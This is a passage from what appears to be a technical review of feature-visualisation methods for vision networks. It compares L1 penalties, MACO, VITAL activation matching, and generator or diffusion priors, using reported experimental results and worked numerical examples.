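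The 174-person experiment from the previous section also tested this map, so it is the closest available test of whether hiding the background helps. Each participant saw MACO images with the map, MACO images without it, Fourier images or no images, and then judged 57 pairs of partly covered photographs. Seeing MACO images rather than no images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 without the map and by about 2.0 with it. Neither the difference between the two MACO groups nor the difference between Fourier images and no images was statistically significant.

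The map therefore had no measurable benefit. This is only indirect evidence about an L1 penalty, because the map fades pixels without changing the pattern. The experiment also tested only class outputs, for which the surroundings may be a useful clue.

### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations have the same distribution in each channel as those of 50 reference images. For a class output, these are random training photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the crops that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

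1. The program records the activations of the reference images at several layers.
2. For each channel, it sorts every reference image's activations from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists.
3. It sorts the synthesised image's activations in the same way and computes the squared differences between values of equal rank.
4. It changes the pixels to reduce these differences.

Suppose a channel has the activations 2, 5, 1 and 4 at four positions, and the sorted reference values are 0, 1, 1 and 6. Matching by rank gives the four positions the targets 1, 6, 0 and 1. The mean squared difference is 3, and most of it comes from the fourth position, where the second strong response, 4, has a target of 1. The loss therefore discourages repeated copies of a pattern but does not determine where the one strong response occurs.

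The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, assigned to the intended class. DeepInversion, one of the baselines, also uses activation statistics but maximises the class score as well.

| Network | Photographs | *VITAL* | DeepInversion | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
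| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 63.5 | not reported | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 68.2 | not reported | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 56.0 | not reported | 17.5 | 10.3 |

These large gains in recognisability reveal little about the class output, because the loss in the basic version of the method does not contain the class score. The label selects the photographs, and the network's earlier layers determine which of their properties the image must match. If most photographs of cows include grass, and some channels respond to grass, the loss rewards grass even if the "cow" output ignores it.

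In one of the paper's tests, adding 5, 10 or 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set for ResNet50 lowered CLIP's accuracy on the synthesised images from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3% respectively. The references had changed the images even though the unit was the same. ResNet50 still classified at least 99.8% of the images correctly, so the problem would not have shown up in its own accuracy.

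For units inside the network, *VITAL* reduces this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit. When the researchers tried the same weighting on the class output "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap and spore colour. They describe this as a trade-off, since people find a whole mushroom easier to understand but the image made with weighting is closer to what the network uses.

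The results for inner units are better evidence of fidelity. Across 90 units of ResNet50, a *VITAL* image activated the unit more strongly than a photograph from the unit's top 50 about 56% of the time, compared with 31% for Fourier and 26% for MACO. In a study of nine inner units, 42 participants correctly predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph in 95% of trials with *VITAL*, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier.

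The larger study, with 58 participants, also favoured *VITAL*. But in one of its tasks, participants judged how well each image matched photographs that strongly activate the unit, and the method optimises its images to match such photographs.

### Generators and diffusion models

A generator G is a network that has learnt to turn a list of numbers z, called a code, into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels and maximises

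a(G(z)) − R(z)

The gradient runs from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code.

Some methods steer a diffusion model through its text input. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate an image that activates the chosen neurons. *DiG-IN* (2023) begins with "a photograph of a" followed by an object name, then optimises the numerical form of the prompt, because ordinary prompts did not produce large activations. Zhou and colleagues argue that text limits these methods, because a unit may respond to something that words describe poorly.

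Their own method draws images from the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x))/Z

where p(x) is the probability of an image under the natural distribution, which a diffusion model approximates. The activation is s(x), β sets its influence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to features of DINOv3, a large vision model.

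The formula also shows that even a perfect generator would add content the unit does not respond to. Suppose 9% of photographs show a bird on a branch, 1% show a bird against plain sky, and the rest show no bird. A unit has an activation of 5 for any bird and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, about 94% of the generated images contain a bird. Nine in ten of those birds sit on a branch, as in the photographs, because the factor exp(5β) is the same for both kinds of bird picture. Raising β makes images without birds rarer but does not change the proportion of birds on branches.

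Research on the brain's visual areas faces the same problem. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* points out that a face-shaped image may reflect a generator's knowledge of faces rather than a region's preference for them. The paper uses no generator, and its images for the face area still contain eyes and noses, although it replaced one of the five images with the clearest face its program had produced. Its images for an area that responds to scenes show only parallel lines. A generator might have turned these lines into a building, which would be easier to name but harder to attribute to the region. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) also synthesises images for brain regions without a generator.

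Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, rely fully on a generator. They train a small network to turn CLIP's numerical descriptions of photographs into codes. Training pulls photographs that strongly activate the target towards one centre μ, and photographs that suppress it towards another. To make a preferred image, the program moves a photograph's code z towards μ,

z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z

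and a frozen diffusion model draws the result. For the brain's face area, the predicted activation rose by 0.89, compared with 0.98 for BrainACTIV, an earlier diffusion method. The FID was much better, at 154 against 256. The method raised activation more than BrainACTIV in several less-studied regions. All these activations are predictions from another network, not measurements of people viewing the images.

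Zhao and colleagues also tested units in two artificial networks, but report only individual examples. For some early-layer units, the ten most activating photographs had no obvious common pattern, yet the generated images were uniform. This uniformity is weak evidence of a single preference, because with α = 1 every photograph receives the same code, so the images would look alike for any unit.

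Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied features inside Stable Diffusion, starting each search from an image that the model generated while the chosen feature was amplified. Comparing the result with this starting image helps show where a pattern came from. One feature consistently produced diagonal strokes that were not in its starting images, so the search must have created them. At one stage of the diffusion process, a feature for human figures produced plain pictures resembling the starting image, and its activation was only 1.8. While tuning the method, they also saw a house-like shape, but it appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed, so it had nothing to do with the unit.

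### Sparse features and sparse pixels

The diagonal strokes belong to a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that *SALVE* also uses. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts that single neurons often mix. "Sparse" here means that few of the autoencoder's features are active for any one image, not that the image has many blank pixels.

The autoencoder changes the target a(x) and a pixel penalty changes R(x), so either can be used without the other. The diagonal feature is a sparse internal feature, but its image fills the whole frame, and a strong L1 penalty on the pixels might break its strokes into fragments.

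In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to synthesise an image for the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision, then checked whether the image preserved that decision. For a vision transformer, it did so in 11% of cases with ordinary units and 99% with sparse-autoencoder features. For ResNet-50, using autoencoder features lowered the figure from 92% to 83%. MACO constrained the pixels in the same way each time, so the transformer's improvement came from a better choice of target, not a sparser image.

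### What a norm penalty can still do

The methods differ most in what they show where the unit has no preference.

| Method | Assumption about a plausible image | Likely content where the unit has no preference |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Most pixels have the baseline colour | Blank areas |
| MACO | Each wave has its average strength in photographs | Texture, which the importance map may hide |
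| *VITAL* | Activations are distributed as in the reference images | Features common in those images |
| Generator or diffusion model | The generator could have drawn it | Typical surroundings |

With an L1 penalty, a pattern appears only if the network's gradient supports it, because the penalty only pulls pixels towards the baseline. The pattern may still be an adversarial texture, and any smoothness term can alter its shape. A generator, by contrast, can add a branch that the unit's gradient does not support at all. An L1 image is therefore stronger evidence that the unit responds to the visible patterns than that it ignores whatever is missing.

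This makes a simple penalty useful as a check. If a generator draws a bird on a branch, a second search can use the penalty instead of the generator. If the branch reappears, the generator is unlikely to be its only source. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, since the penalty may have removed a branch that contributed only weakly to the activation.

For large recent networks, such a check may produce only noise. When Fel and colleagues compared methods, optimising pixels directly gave the least plausible images for all three networks, even with ten transformations. They list no L1 penalty for that baseline, but L1 does not target the high frequencies that spoil these images.

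Some methods also keep norm penalties as minor terms. *VITAL* adds an L2 penalty and a total variation penalty, each weighted 0.000003 for inner units, and the TRIBE v2 study penalises the squared L2 norm of the Fourier coefficients. None of these terms is meant to blank the background.

The case for an L1 penalty is strongest for data that has a meaningful zero but no good generative model, such as some medical recordings. A diffusion prior needs a model trained on similar data, and *VITAL* needs suitable reference examples, but an L1 penalty needs only a baseline. MACO's average magnitudes are also easy to compute for recordings, but fixing them could remove the difference a researcher is looking for. In Truong and colleagues' brain-recording study, for example, fixed magnitudes would give both outputs the same total strength at 7 to 8 Hz, so researchers could no longer use the peak there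 to tell them apart.
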